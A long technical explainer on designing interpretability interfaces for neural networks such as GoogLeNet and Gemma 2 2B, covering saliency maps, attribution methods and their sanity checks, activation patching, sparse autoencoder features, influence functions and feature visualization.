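# Design choices for interpretability interfaces: what they show, how they show it, and which layers they draw on

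## The parts of an interpretability interface

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, not from rules a programmer wrote, so reading its code explains very little. To find out why a network labelled a photograph "labrador retriever", someone has to look at the numbers it computed from the photograph, and there are usually far too many to read. An interpretability interface is a display, often interactive, that turns some of these numbers into something a person can examine, such as a heatmap laid over the photograph or a ranked list of words. The designer chooses which numbers to show and how to show them, and those choices determine most of what a user can learn from the interface.

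### Two example networks

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, an image classifier that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The network has 22 layers. A layer is a stage of the calculation that computes new numbers from those it receives from the stage before. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations.

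GoogLeNet applies the same set of detectors at every position in the image, so the activations of one layer form a block, with two dimensions for position and a third for the detector. Each detector is called a channel, and one channel at one position is a neuron. The layer that researchers label mixed4d, about two thirds of the way through, has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, which makes 103,488 activations for one photograph. An output step converts the last activations into a score for each class, and the scores into probabilities.

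A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model described in *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), has 26 layers and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. In an example from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), it completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same prompt on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt makes a good test case because the word "Texas" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, so only a model's internals can show whether it gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas.

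Gemma 2 2B keeps a vector of 2,304 numbers at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than the token at that position, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's models. By the last layer, it has changed so much that the model's output step can turn it into a score for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying it by one fixed matrix. Across all layers, a ten-token prompt produces about 600,000 numbers in the residual stream alone.

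The inputs and outputs of either network are easy to read because they are pixels and class names, or tokens. The layers in between have no labels, and single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, chose GoogLeNet for their demonstrations because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but even there they found some that responded to both cats and cars. Lindsey and colleagues describe such mixing as typical of language models. Much recent work therefore looks instead for features, which are directions in the space of activations that researchers take to represent single concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It is not yet known whether the learned directions match the concepts that a network represents, and McDougall,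 Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call the directions "latents" to distinguish them from those concepts.

### Five choices

By 2018 machine-learning researchers had several methods for looking at the middle of a network. Feature visualization synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or channel. Attribution estimates how much one part of a network contributed to another part, or to the output. Dimensionality reduction compresses long lists of numbers into short ones. Olah and colleagues complained that researchers had developed these methods separately and had put little work into the displays that people would use. Specialists in human-computer interaction were building rich displays but had not engaged deeply with the new methods. Olah and colleagues called the resulting displays "impoverished interfaces". The standard example was the saliency map, a simple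 heatmap over the input image.

The habit persists. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), which covers 51 tools for controlling image generators, starts from nearly the same complaint that developers present each technique as an independent system, which makes the techniques hard to compare.

The remedy of Olah and colleagues was a small grammar. An interface is a union of elements, and five choices define each element:

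- Content is the quantity on display, such as how active a neuron is or how much it influenced the output.
- Presentation is the form in which the content reaches the user. The same quantity can appear as an image, a heatmap, a graph or a sentence.
- The layer is the stage of the network from which the content comes. It can be the input or the output as well as anything in between.
- Units are the pieces into which the designer divides that layer. In mixed4d they could be 103,488 neurons, 528 channels or 196 positions. (The article's word is "atoms".)
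- Operations transform the content before display, for example by filtering it, grouping it or projecting it onto another layer.

The article also draws the scheme as a grid in which each cell pairs a layer with a way of dividing it. Activations appear as points because each belongs to one place in the network, and attributions appear as lines because each connects two places. Readers can quickly see which parts of the network an interface covers.

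### Three displays taken apart

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the original form of the saliency map. For a given image and class, the method computes how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A colour image has three values per pixel, so an image the size of GoogLeNet's input yields 150,528 rates of change. The method drops their signs and keeps only the largest of the three at each pixel, which leaves 50,176 numbers to draw as a heatmap. A bright point on the heatmap marks a pixel where a change would move the score, but the user can't tell whether brightening that pixel in the image would raise or lower the score.

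The maps still contain usable information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network trained only on image labels. None of their five guesses was correct on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had trained on boxes.

Saliency maps show much less about why the network labeled an image "dog" than about which pixels influenced that label. Olah and colleagues objected that a pixel is a poor unit for an explanation because its meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes with brightness or contrast. They added that a standard map covers one class at a time and has nothing for the user to click on.

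"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses the semantic dictionary as its basic element, which describes activations in a hidden layer. At the position in layer mixed4d that covers a dog's ear, for example, the network computes 528 activations, which in raw form are just numbers, such as 4.2 for channel 97. The semantic dictionary pairs each activation with a feature visualization of the neuron that produced it and sorts the pairs by activation, largest first. The top of the list then shows pictures that look like a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

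Olah and colleagues chose pictures over words because they decided that words, though they take less room, lose too much information. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences. For a network that processes sound, they suggested audio clips.

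The article's opening figure combines elements in order to compare two candidate classes for one photograph. It starts from the channels of mixed4d and shows each as a feature visualization. It then estimates how much every channel contributed to each of the two classes, and filters the channels accordingly. When the user hovers over one of those that remain, a heatmap shows where in the photograph that channel was active. In terms of the scheme this is two elements, joined by the hover:

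| | Saliency map | Semantic dictionary | Opening figure: list | Opening figure: on hover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Rate of change of a class score | Activation | Contribution to two class scores | Activation |
| Presentation | Heatmap | Synthesised images | Synthesised images | Heatmap |
| Layer | Input | Any hidden layer | mixed4d | mixed4d |
| Units | Pixels | Neurons | Channels | Positions within one channel |
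| Operations | Drop sign, keep largest of three colours | Sort by size | Filter by class | Select one channel |

### Changing one choice

A designer can use the scheme to change one entry in such a column and see what interface results. For example, the opening figure divides mixed4d by channel and shows how much each channel contributes to a class. If the designer keeps the same layer and content but divides the layer by position, the list of detectors becomes a coarse map of 196 cells. The user can then see which part of the photograph supported "labrador retriever", but no longer which detector was responsible. The channel version identifies the floppy-ear detector without showing where in the photograph it mattered. Olah and colleagues thought both versions left out important information, so their figure shows the location on hover.

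Changing the content can matter just as much. Sorting a semantic dictionary by activation shows what the network detected most strongly, while sorting the same pictures by contribution to a class shows which detections contributed most to that class. The two orders can differ a lot, because a network may respond strongly to a fence behind a dog without the fence affecting the label.

The choices are not fully independent, though. Grad-CAM, a popular successor to the saliency map, changes the layer, the content and the operations together. It draws its heatmap from a hidden layer, typically the last one that still has positions, where the activations carry more information about the class than single pixels do. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, the method measures how sensitive the class score is to each channel, averages that sensitivity over all positions to get one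 weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive part. In GoogLeNet the resulting map would have 7 by 7 cells, which software can stretch over the photograph. The map shows activation weighted by sensitivity, whereas a saliency map shows sensitivity alone. Grad-CAM also discards evidence against the class, which the saliency map mixes with evidence in its favour. Differences between the two maps are therefore probably not due to the layer alone.

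Language models offer a cleaner example. The logit lens takes the residual stream at one token and layer, such as the word "is" in the Dallas prompt halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and applies the output step directly, skipping the remaining layers. It displays the result as a ranked list of tokens. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates what the later layers do to such vectors on average, over many prompts. The layer, units and presentation are the same, but the logit lens shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, while the Jacobian lens shows which words the activation makes more likely, now or later in the text.

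An interface can also divide the same vector into features from a sparse autoencoder, so that it lists concepts instead of tokens. An attribution graph shows influence instead of activity, drawn as arrows between features across layers. Lindsey and colleagues used one to trace a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

A designer can't tell from this list of parts which combination to build. Olah and colleagues called their interfaces speculative and reported no user tests. They also considered the list incomplete. They expected later designers to display training examples, so that a user could find out which training photographs had most caused the floppy-ear detectors to fire. They also suggested adding the network's parameters, which would let people act on a network through the interface as well as look at it.

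### A scheme that starts from the user

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent scheme, which sorts interfaces by interaction, target, referent and purpose. Interaction is what the user does: inspect the model's internals, steer its behaviour by pushing activations up or down, or edit it by making a targeted change to a representation or parameter. Target is the part of the model the user can access, whether activations, components such as channels, circuits (small subnetworks that carry out one behaviour) or parameters. Referent is what researchers take that part to represent, which may be a concept, a computation, information about the user or a behaviour. Purpose covers five aims: understanding the mechanism, making sense of a subject outside the model, supporting a decision, auditing and control.

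The scheme uses General Morphological Analysis, a method that breaks a field into a few facets with a few values each and then considers every combination. Here there are 240 combinations (3 × 4 × 4 × 5), and Huang and colleagues rule out those that cannot work, such as steering applied to parameters. Most of the remaining combinations have no tool yet, and the main purpose of the analysis is to find such gaps.

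They placed eleven existing interfaces in this space. Seven let users change something as well as look. Eight work on activations and none on parameters. Only three are for people without technical training. One of those, TalkTuner, shows users what a chatbot's activations encode about their demographic traits and lets them alter it. The five choices of 2018 are enough to describe TalkTuner's display accurately, but they don't cover the user's ability to alter what it shows, or the fact that this user is a member of the public who wants some control over a conversation.

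The scheme's weakness is that none of its four dimensions covers presentation or operations. Huang and colleagues give visualization a single paragraph, which matches grids to the logit lens and graphs to circuits, and they treat the type of user as a general consideration that cuts across the dimensions. As a result, two tools for exploring the features of sparse autoencoders, SAE Semantic Explorer and Concept Explorer, have identical entries in all four columns of their table. So do Neural Transparency, which charts the personality traits that a custom chatbot's instructions are likely to produce, and its successor, whose display updates after every turn of the conversation. The scheme therefore misses the difference between a fixed chart and one that updates, which is central to deciding what to put on a screen.

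The scheme also groups the second and twenty-fifth layers of Gemma 2 2B together under "activations", although the residual stream contains very different things at those two depths. Saliency maps have no obvious place in it, since none of the four targets is the input. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the scheme around language models with a residual stream, and that some of its cells may need redefining for other networks.

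The five choices describe a display in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. The other scheme's dimensions of interaction and purpose record what the display is for, which we need to know to judge whether a given choice was good.

### Two tests

Whatever its purpose, a display can fail by misrepresenting the network or by being impossible to understand.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a display reflects what the model computes. The most direct way to check it is to intervene on the model. Lindsey and colleagues built their attribution graphs from a replacement model, which is more readable than the original but only approximates it. A path through "Texas" in the graph was therefore a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence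 for one path on one prompt. They judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An interface can show accurate numbers and still mislead its reader. Olah and colleagues asked that using an interface not lead people to wrong conclusions about the model, which is stricter than asking that every value on the screen be correct. The values in a saliency map, for example, are correct by construction because they are rates of change. But *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a bright pixel as one that the network is "looking at", and a reader who takes the phrase literally will believe more than the calculation supports.

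Olah and colleagues called the second test "human scale". A complete display of mixed4d would be faithful but too large to be useful, because it would have 103,488 neurons to study for one photograph. They estimated that even with channels as units, going through the long tail of channels that slightly affect the output would take hours. Lindsey and colleagues cut their graphs down to the most important parts and merged related features by hand, but they still warn that their interactive viewer is fairly complex and takes time to learn.

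Every cut of that kind also makes the display somewhat less faithful to the model. Merging GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors into one group makes the picture readable, but a user can no longer tell whether the droop of the ear or its length tipped the decision towards "labrador retriever".

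## What quantity is shown: activity, influence or the effect of a change

Suppose GoogLeNet has labelled a photograph "labrador retriever", and a designer wants to show how one floppy-ear detector contributed. The designer could show any of five quantities. The detector's activation shows how strongly it responded to this photograph. An attribution estimates how much that response added to the labrador score. An intervention replaces the activation with another value and records how the score changes. The detector's weights, which are the same for every photograph, show what it responds to and what it passes on in general. The training photographs that shaped the detector show what it learned from. These quantities can give different impressions of the same detector, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

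### Activity and attribution

Activations are exact and take little extra computation to obtain, because the network computes them anyway, but they don't show whether something the network detected, such as the fence behind the dog, affected its answer.

Attribution is an attempt to measure what mattered. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses about the simplest version there is:

attribution = activation × gradient

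The gradient is the rate at which the class score rises as the unit's activation rises. For example, unit A has an activation of 3.0 and a gradient of 0.1, which multiply to an attribution of 0.3. Unit B has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 2.0, which give an attribution of 1.0. A ranks first by activation, with six times B's activity, but B ranks first by attribution, with more than three times A's influence. B also ranks above A by gradient alone, the quantity in a saliency map, with a gradient twenty times as large. However, sorting by gradient would rank a unit with a gradient of 5.0 and an activation of zero above both, although that unit contributed nothing to this score.

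A negative attribution means that the unit counted against the class. The attribution of a group of units is the sum of its members' attributions, which makes it easy to merge several floppy-ear detectors into one entry.

Applying this formula directly to GoogLeNet produced noisy heatmaps by position, with a checkerboard pattern. Some stages of the network pass on only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so one position there receives all the gradient. Olah and colleagues shared the gradient among neighbouring positions in proportion to their activations, and cancelled out the checkerboard. This made the heatmaps easier to read, but they no longer showed exactly the quantity in the formula.

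### Where the straight line goes wrong

Multiplying an activation by its gradient assumes that the score would keep changing at its current rate as the activation fell to zero. Networks are not linear, so this assumption can fail completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero, even though reducing x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. Something similar could happen to a floppy-ear detector if a photograph showed a labrador so clearly that slightly increasing the detector's activation would not change the score.

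Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the slope along the whole way instead of only at the end. It needs a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. For each input value xᵢ with baseline value xᵢ′, the attribution is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in xᵢ. In the tiny example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They say the method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, whereas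 the simple formula needs one gradient.

The baseline is one of two choices in the method that a user won't see in the finished heatmap. If the baseline is a black image, the black pixels of a black labrador are identical to it, so the formula gives them an attribution of exactly zero, however much the network relied on them.

The other choice is the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line, the first input is always the smaller one, so it receives all the credit. A different method switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over both orders, and gives each input half the credit. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that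 treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supply four new sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. These axioms probably won't reassure someone who doubts that the straight line is the right path for a given network.

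*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* addressed the same concern in 2018. Olah and colleagues accepted that attribution could depend on the path and suggested that interfaces might show users how much it does, but they didn't think path-dependence dominated their own displays. They believed attribution between adjacent layers was well founded, because the step from one layer to the next is essentially linear and a straight-line estimate therefore misses little. For longer distances they relied on experience, having found attribution from the output to high-level features much more consistent than attribution to the input. The argument about adjacent layers is a good one, but it gives less support to a display of how channels in mixed4d affect the final score, since several layers separate mixed4d from the output.

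### Sanity checks on saliency maps

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because every experiment they could think of left an ambiguity. If a heatmap looked wrong, the method might be at fault, the network might really be using the wrong pixels, or altering the pixels might have disrupted the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses a more modest test, based on the idea that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

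"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reset the weights of Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, to random values block by block in 17 stages, starting from the output, and redrew the saliency maps at each stage. In a separate test, it trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared their saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

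Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed a lot, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, hardly changed even when no trained weights were left. They resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network or training. People had presumably found these maps convincing because they outlined the object well.

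Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several stages of randomization, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which leaves traces of the image in the map. The signs of the attributions, however, became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. If the designer drops the sign just before display, as the original saliency map does, the randomized network's map looks like the trained network's, whereas a map that keeps the sign and shows it in two colours passes the numerical test.

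In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues found problems with the checks themselves. The checks reward any map that changes, so a map of pure random noise does very well. Resetting the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the randomized network can't respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the reset. When they instead covered parts of the image and measured how the network's score changed, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

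Whether a method passes the sanity checks also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomization and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to it, which agrees with Adebayo and colleagues.

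Researchers still use the check, and it still reveals problems. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a classifier of crop diseases. After the final classifier was randomized, Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals, while maps from SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.75. SmoothGrad also pointed at diseased spots more often, so a user who judged the maps on that basis would have chosen the method that depended less on what the classifier had learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Given the work of Binder and colleagues, even "necessary" seems a little strong, and a failed check is perhaps best treated as a reason to investigate a method rather than discard it.

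### Changing an activation and watching the output

Activation patching avoids the question of slopes by making the change and looking at the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, demonstrate it on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model, in three runs:

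1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The software saves the activations.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again. At layer 20, the software replaces the residual-stream vector at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the vector that the first run had at "Tower". The remaining layers then compute as usual from this altered state, and the model predicts "Paris".

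The two prompts differ as little as possible, so that the patch carries little besides the identity of the landmark. A logit lens reading of the "Tower" vector had already ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, but that only showed what the vector contained. The patch shows that the later layers use this information, because replacing one vector was enough, in this context, to change the output from "Rome" to "Paris".

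The result doesn't rule out that the landmark is also stored at neighbouring layers or other positions, and a different site could matter more for another pair of landmarks. Researchers therefore repeat the patch across layers, positions and many prompt pairs, and plot how much the output changes each time. Patching also can't detect whatever the two prompts have in common, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a similar example about the capitals of France and Italy. Both runs output a city, so patching between them can't show how the model determines that the answer should be a city.

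The plotted effect also depends on how the experimenter measures the output and alters the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different choices could lead to different conclusions. It recommended swapping in a comparable token, as the Colosseum example does, partly because other alterations seemed to put the model into states it would not normally reach.

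Patching itself can create such states. In the third run, layer 20 holds a "Tower" vector in the middle of a sentence about the Colosseum, a combination that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods shift activations away from the model's natural ones, and showed that these shifts can activate circuits that are normally dormant. The output then changes as the experimenter predicted, but through a route that the model doesn't use on real text. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes how one team showed that a patch to part of a vector can succeed through a dormant pathway, and another team objected that this may not be common in practice. Copying a whole vector from a real run, as in the Eiffel Tower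 example, is probably less likely to cause this problem than mixing two vectors.

One successful patch is good evidence about one site on one pair of prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a stronger case, in which patching restores the behaviour, deleting the component destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to prompts that weren't used to find it. An interface that displays patching results can encourage these further tests by making follow-up experiments as easy to run as the first.

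### Estimating patches with gradients

Patching takes a lot of compute because each patch requires another run of the network. Patching each neuron of mixed4d separately for one photograph would take 103,488 runs, so interfaces that need scores for thousands of units mostly use gradients instead. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every possible patch at once by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the original and replacement activations. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *RelP* (2025). Activation times gradient is the special case where the replacement value is zero.

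Unlike saliency maps, gradient estimates can be checked against a right answer, by running the real patches. Zhang and Wang (2026) did this for fourteen combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error of the estimates by the range of true effects. The result was 7% in the best case and 69% in the worst. The table shows some of the results for two tasks: working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and recalling a fact.

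| Model and task | Gradient estimate | Curvature correction, one step | Curvature correction, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, fact | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M, fact | 69% | 66% | 64% | 64% |

The paper's own correction adds a term for how the slope itself changes, and applying it in several small steps keeps it from overshooting, as it did badly in one case. The correction often helps a great deal, and it is practical on models with eight billion parameters, where integrated gradients for each component would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor, by the paper's estimate. But on factual recall, the kind of task in the Dallas prompt, no method in the table brings Gemma 2 2B's error below 40%.

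In GPT-2, one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) ranked seventh in importance by real patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understated its effect more than fourfold. An interface that listed the top twenty heads by the gradient estimate would have left it out.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the part of the network downstream of the patched component, and very little to the component's own non-linearity. This fits fairly well with the 2018 argument about adjacent layers, that the relationship between two units is closer to linear when less of the network lies between them. The support is indirect because Zhang and Wang measured effects only on the final output. They also propose a score that compares the omitted curvature with the estimate and flags doubtful cases. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 89% of the components whose estimates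 were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of its flags were false alarms. A display could use such a score to mark uncertain attributions, similar to what Olah and colleagues suggested for path-dependence.

Results from other models give more reason for caution about gradient estimates. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimates with real patches in π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions, and found no significant correlation (0.089). For changes to direction words, the gradient method predicted the largest positive effect of any change, while real patching gave a negative one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that estimated and real effects were anti-correlated in a small transformer that had finished training. It attributes this to small gradients, as in the flat stretch of the tiny example,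 because the estimate works best where the gradient is reasonably large. Gradient estimates are still a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but the entries a user will rely on should be checked with a real patch.

### What a unit does across inputs

Activations, attributions and patches all depend on particular inputs, but an interface can also read some of a unit's role directly from the weights, without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) did this for sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

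A sparse autoencoder holds two vectors for each feature: a reading vector, which determines which residual-stream states switch the feature on, and a writing vector, which the feature adds to the reconstructed state when it is on. Multiplying the reading vector by the model's token embeddings gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the tokens with high scores tend to activate the feature when they appear in the input. Multiplying the writing vector by the model's output matrix shows which next tokens the feature promotes. For example, one feature at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

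Most features don't have such a coherent list of top tokens. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its ten top tokens were similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met these criteria on the output side. The thresholds were the median values from one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so the exact share depends partly on that choice. In Llama, features in the early layers matched input tokens but almost never output tokens, while more than half of those in the last layer matched output tokens. A display that used only the output side would make Llama's early features look meaningless.

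A language model that judged the token lists without knowing the classification agreed with it well (average kappa 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but this shows only that the lists look coherent. In a more important test, Liu and Deng deleted features while the model ran. They paired each semantic feature with a non-semantic one of similar strength at the same position. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, deleting the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones. They ran the test on the text that activated each feature most strongly, so the effects in ordinary use are likely to be smaller.

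Many features affect the model in ways that a list of words would not show. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing their keys with the current position's query, which represents the information relevant to that position. Liu and Deng multiplied features' writing vectors with the weights of the next layer's heads to identify features that influence this matching. Deleting one of these features on the query side changed the head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as deleting a comparable feature. On the key side, the change was 9 to 37 times as large.

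Weight-based descriptions suit a reference page about a feature because they are the same for every prompt. For the same reason, they can't show whether the freezer feature was active on the prompt the user is viewing. They also cover only direct routes from a feature to the output or to the next layer's attention, and leave out effects that pass through the layers in between.

### Where a unit came from

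The last kind of content is the training examples that Olah and colleagues hoped later designers would display. The tool for finding them is the influence function, which estimates how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more. Researchers had mostly used it to explain outputs. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, aimed it at hidden units:

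influence of example z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the model's training loss on the example, and f is a score for how well the unit does its job. Both gradients are taken with respect to the unit's own parameters only. Roughly, the formula measures whether the example pushes these parameters towards a higher f. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, corrects for how freely the parameters can move in each direction. It is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation.

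Their main test case was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "B". They traced such heads in four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and then retrained the models on altered data. Removing the most influential examples, at most a tenth of the total, suppressed or delayed the heads. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had neither effect, so the rankings identify examples that causally affect how the heads form.

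Many of the examples came from LaTeX and XML files with repetitive structure, and one was just "Aczg" repeated, so they were not what a person would pick to illustrate the skill. The retrained models had similar induction scores whichever way the data had changed, and the heads kept developing even when training ignored 95% of the examples during a critical period. A panel headed "training examples that created this unit" would overstate the finding, since these examples mostly affected how fast the unit formed.

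Chen and colleagues also applied the method to models with one and seven billion parameters, but lacked the resources to retrain them. They give only a few qualitative examples for sparse autoencoder features. The formula covers only the unit's own parameters, so it misses training examples that acted through earlier parts of the network.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used controlled retraining to test three approximations of influence on model outputs, for both grammar and factual knowledge. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property in question. The photographs listed as influential for a floppy-ear detector might therefore include some without a floppy ear, and a user could not tell from the photographs whether those had helped to form the detector or were listed because of an error in the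 approximation.

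## Showing a unit's meaning with images and examples

Activations, attributions and patching results are numbers attached to unnamed units. A designer can show what a unit means with an image synthesised for it, real inputs that activate it strongly, or a written label. Labels are usually based on those example inputs, so anything misleading in the examples tends to end up in the label.

### Synthesising an image

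Feature visualization produces an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It starts from random noise and, at each step, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the activation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the method for GoogLeNet. Most of the article's pictures took 2,560 steps.

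In symbols, the method looks for the image x that maximises

E[a(t(x))] − λR(x)

Here a is the unit's activation, which is one number for a neuron and the average over all positions for a channel. The small random change t shifts, rotates or resizes the image, and E averages over such changes. R is a penalty for images that don't look natural, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Without t and R, the result is mostly noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. Pooling is probably part of the cause, since it puts a checkerboard into these gradients just as it does into attribution heatmaps. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert group the remedies into three families:

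- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They suppress noise, but also real edges.
- Transformation robustness applies the random changes t before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. The article's recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees.
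- Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. The pictures look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear which details came from the network and which from the second model.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined random transformations with a change of coordinates. Their method adjusts the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the image, rather than its pixels, and scales them so that the fine ones don't dominate. The change improved the pictures a lot, but they couldn't tell whether it only sped up the search or also led to different images. A legible picture therefore depends partly on the unit and partly on how the designer chose to suppress noise, and a user can't tell how much each contributed.

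*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gave two reasons to prefer such pictures to words, besides the nuances that a label would hide. Some things are familiar to the eye but have no good name, like the glittering path the sun makes on rippling water. A network may also learn abstractions so foreign that we have no words for them. These are good reasons to expect words to lose information, but they don't show that people can get that information from a picture. For a truly foreign abstraction, a picture may not be much better than words.

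### Showing real inputs

The main alternative is to run the network over a large dataset and display the inputs that activated the unit most. These can differ from the influential training examples in the previous section, which helped form the unit. For a language model, the interface lists text excerpts with each token shaded by how active the unit was there, and the reader looks for what the darkest tokens have in common. Excerpts are the usual choice for text because feature visualization makes small adjustments to the input, which is hard to do with tokens because they can only be replaced whole.

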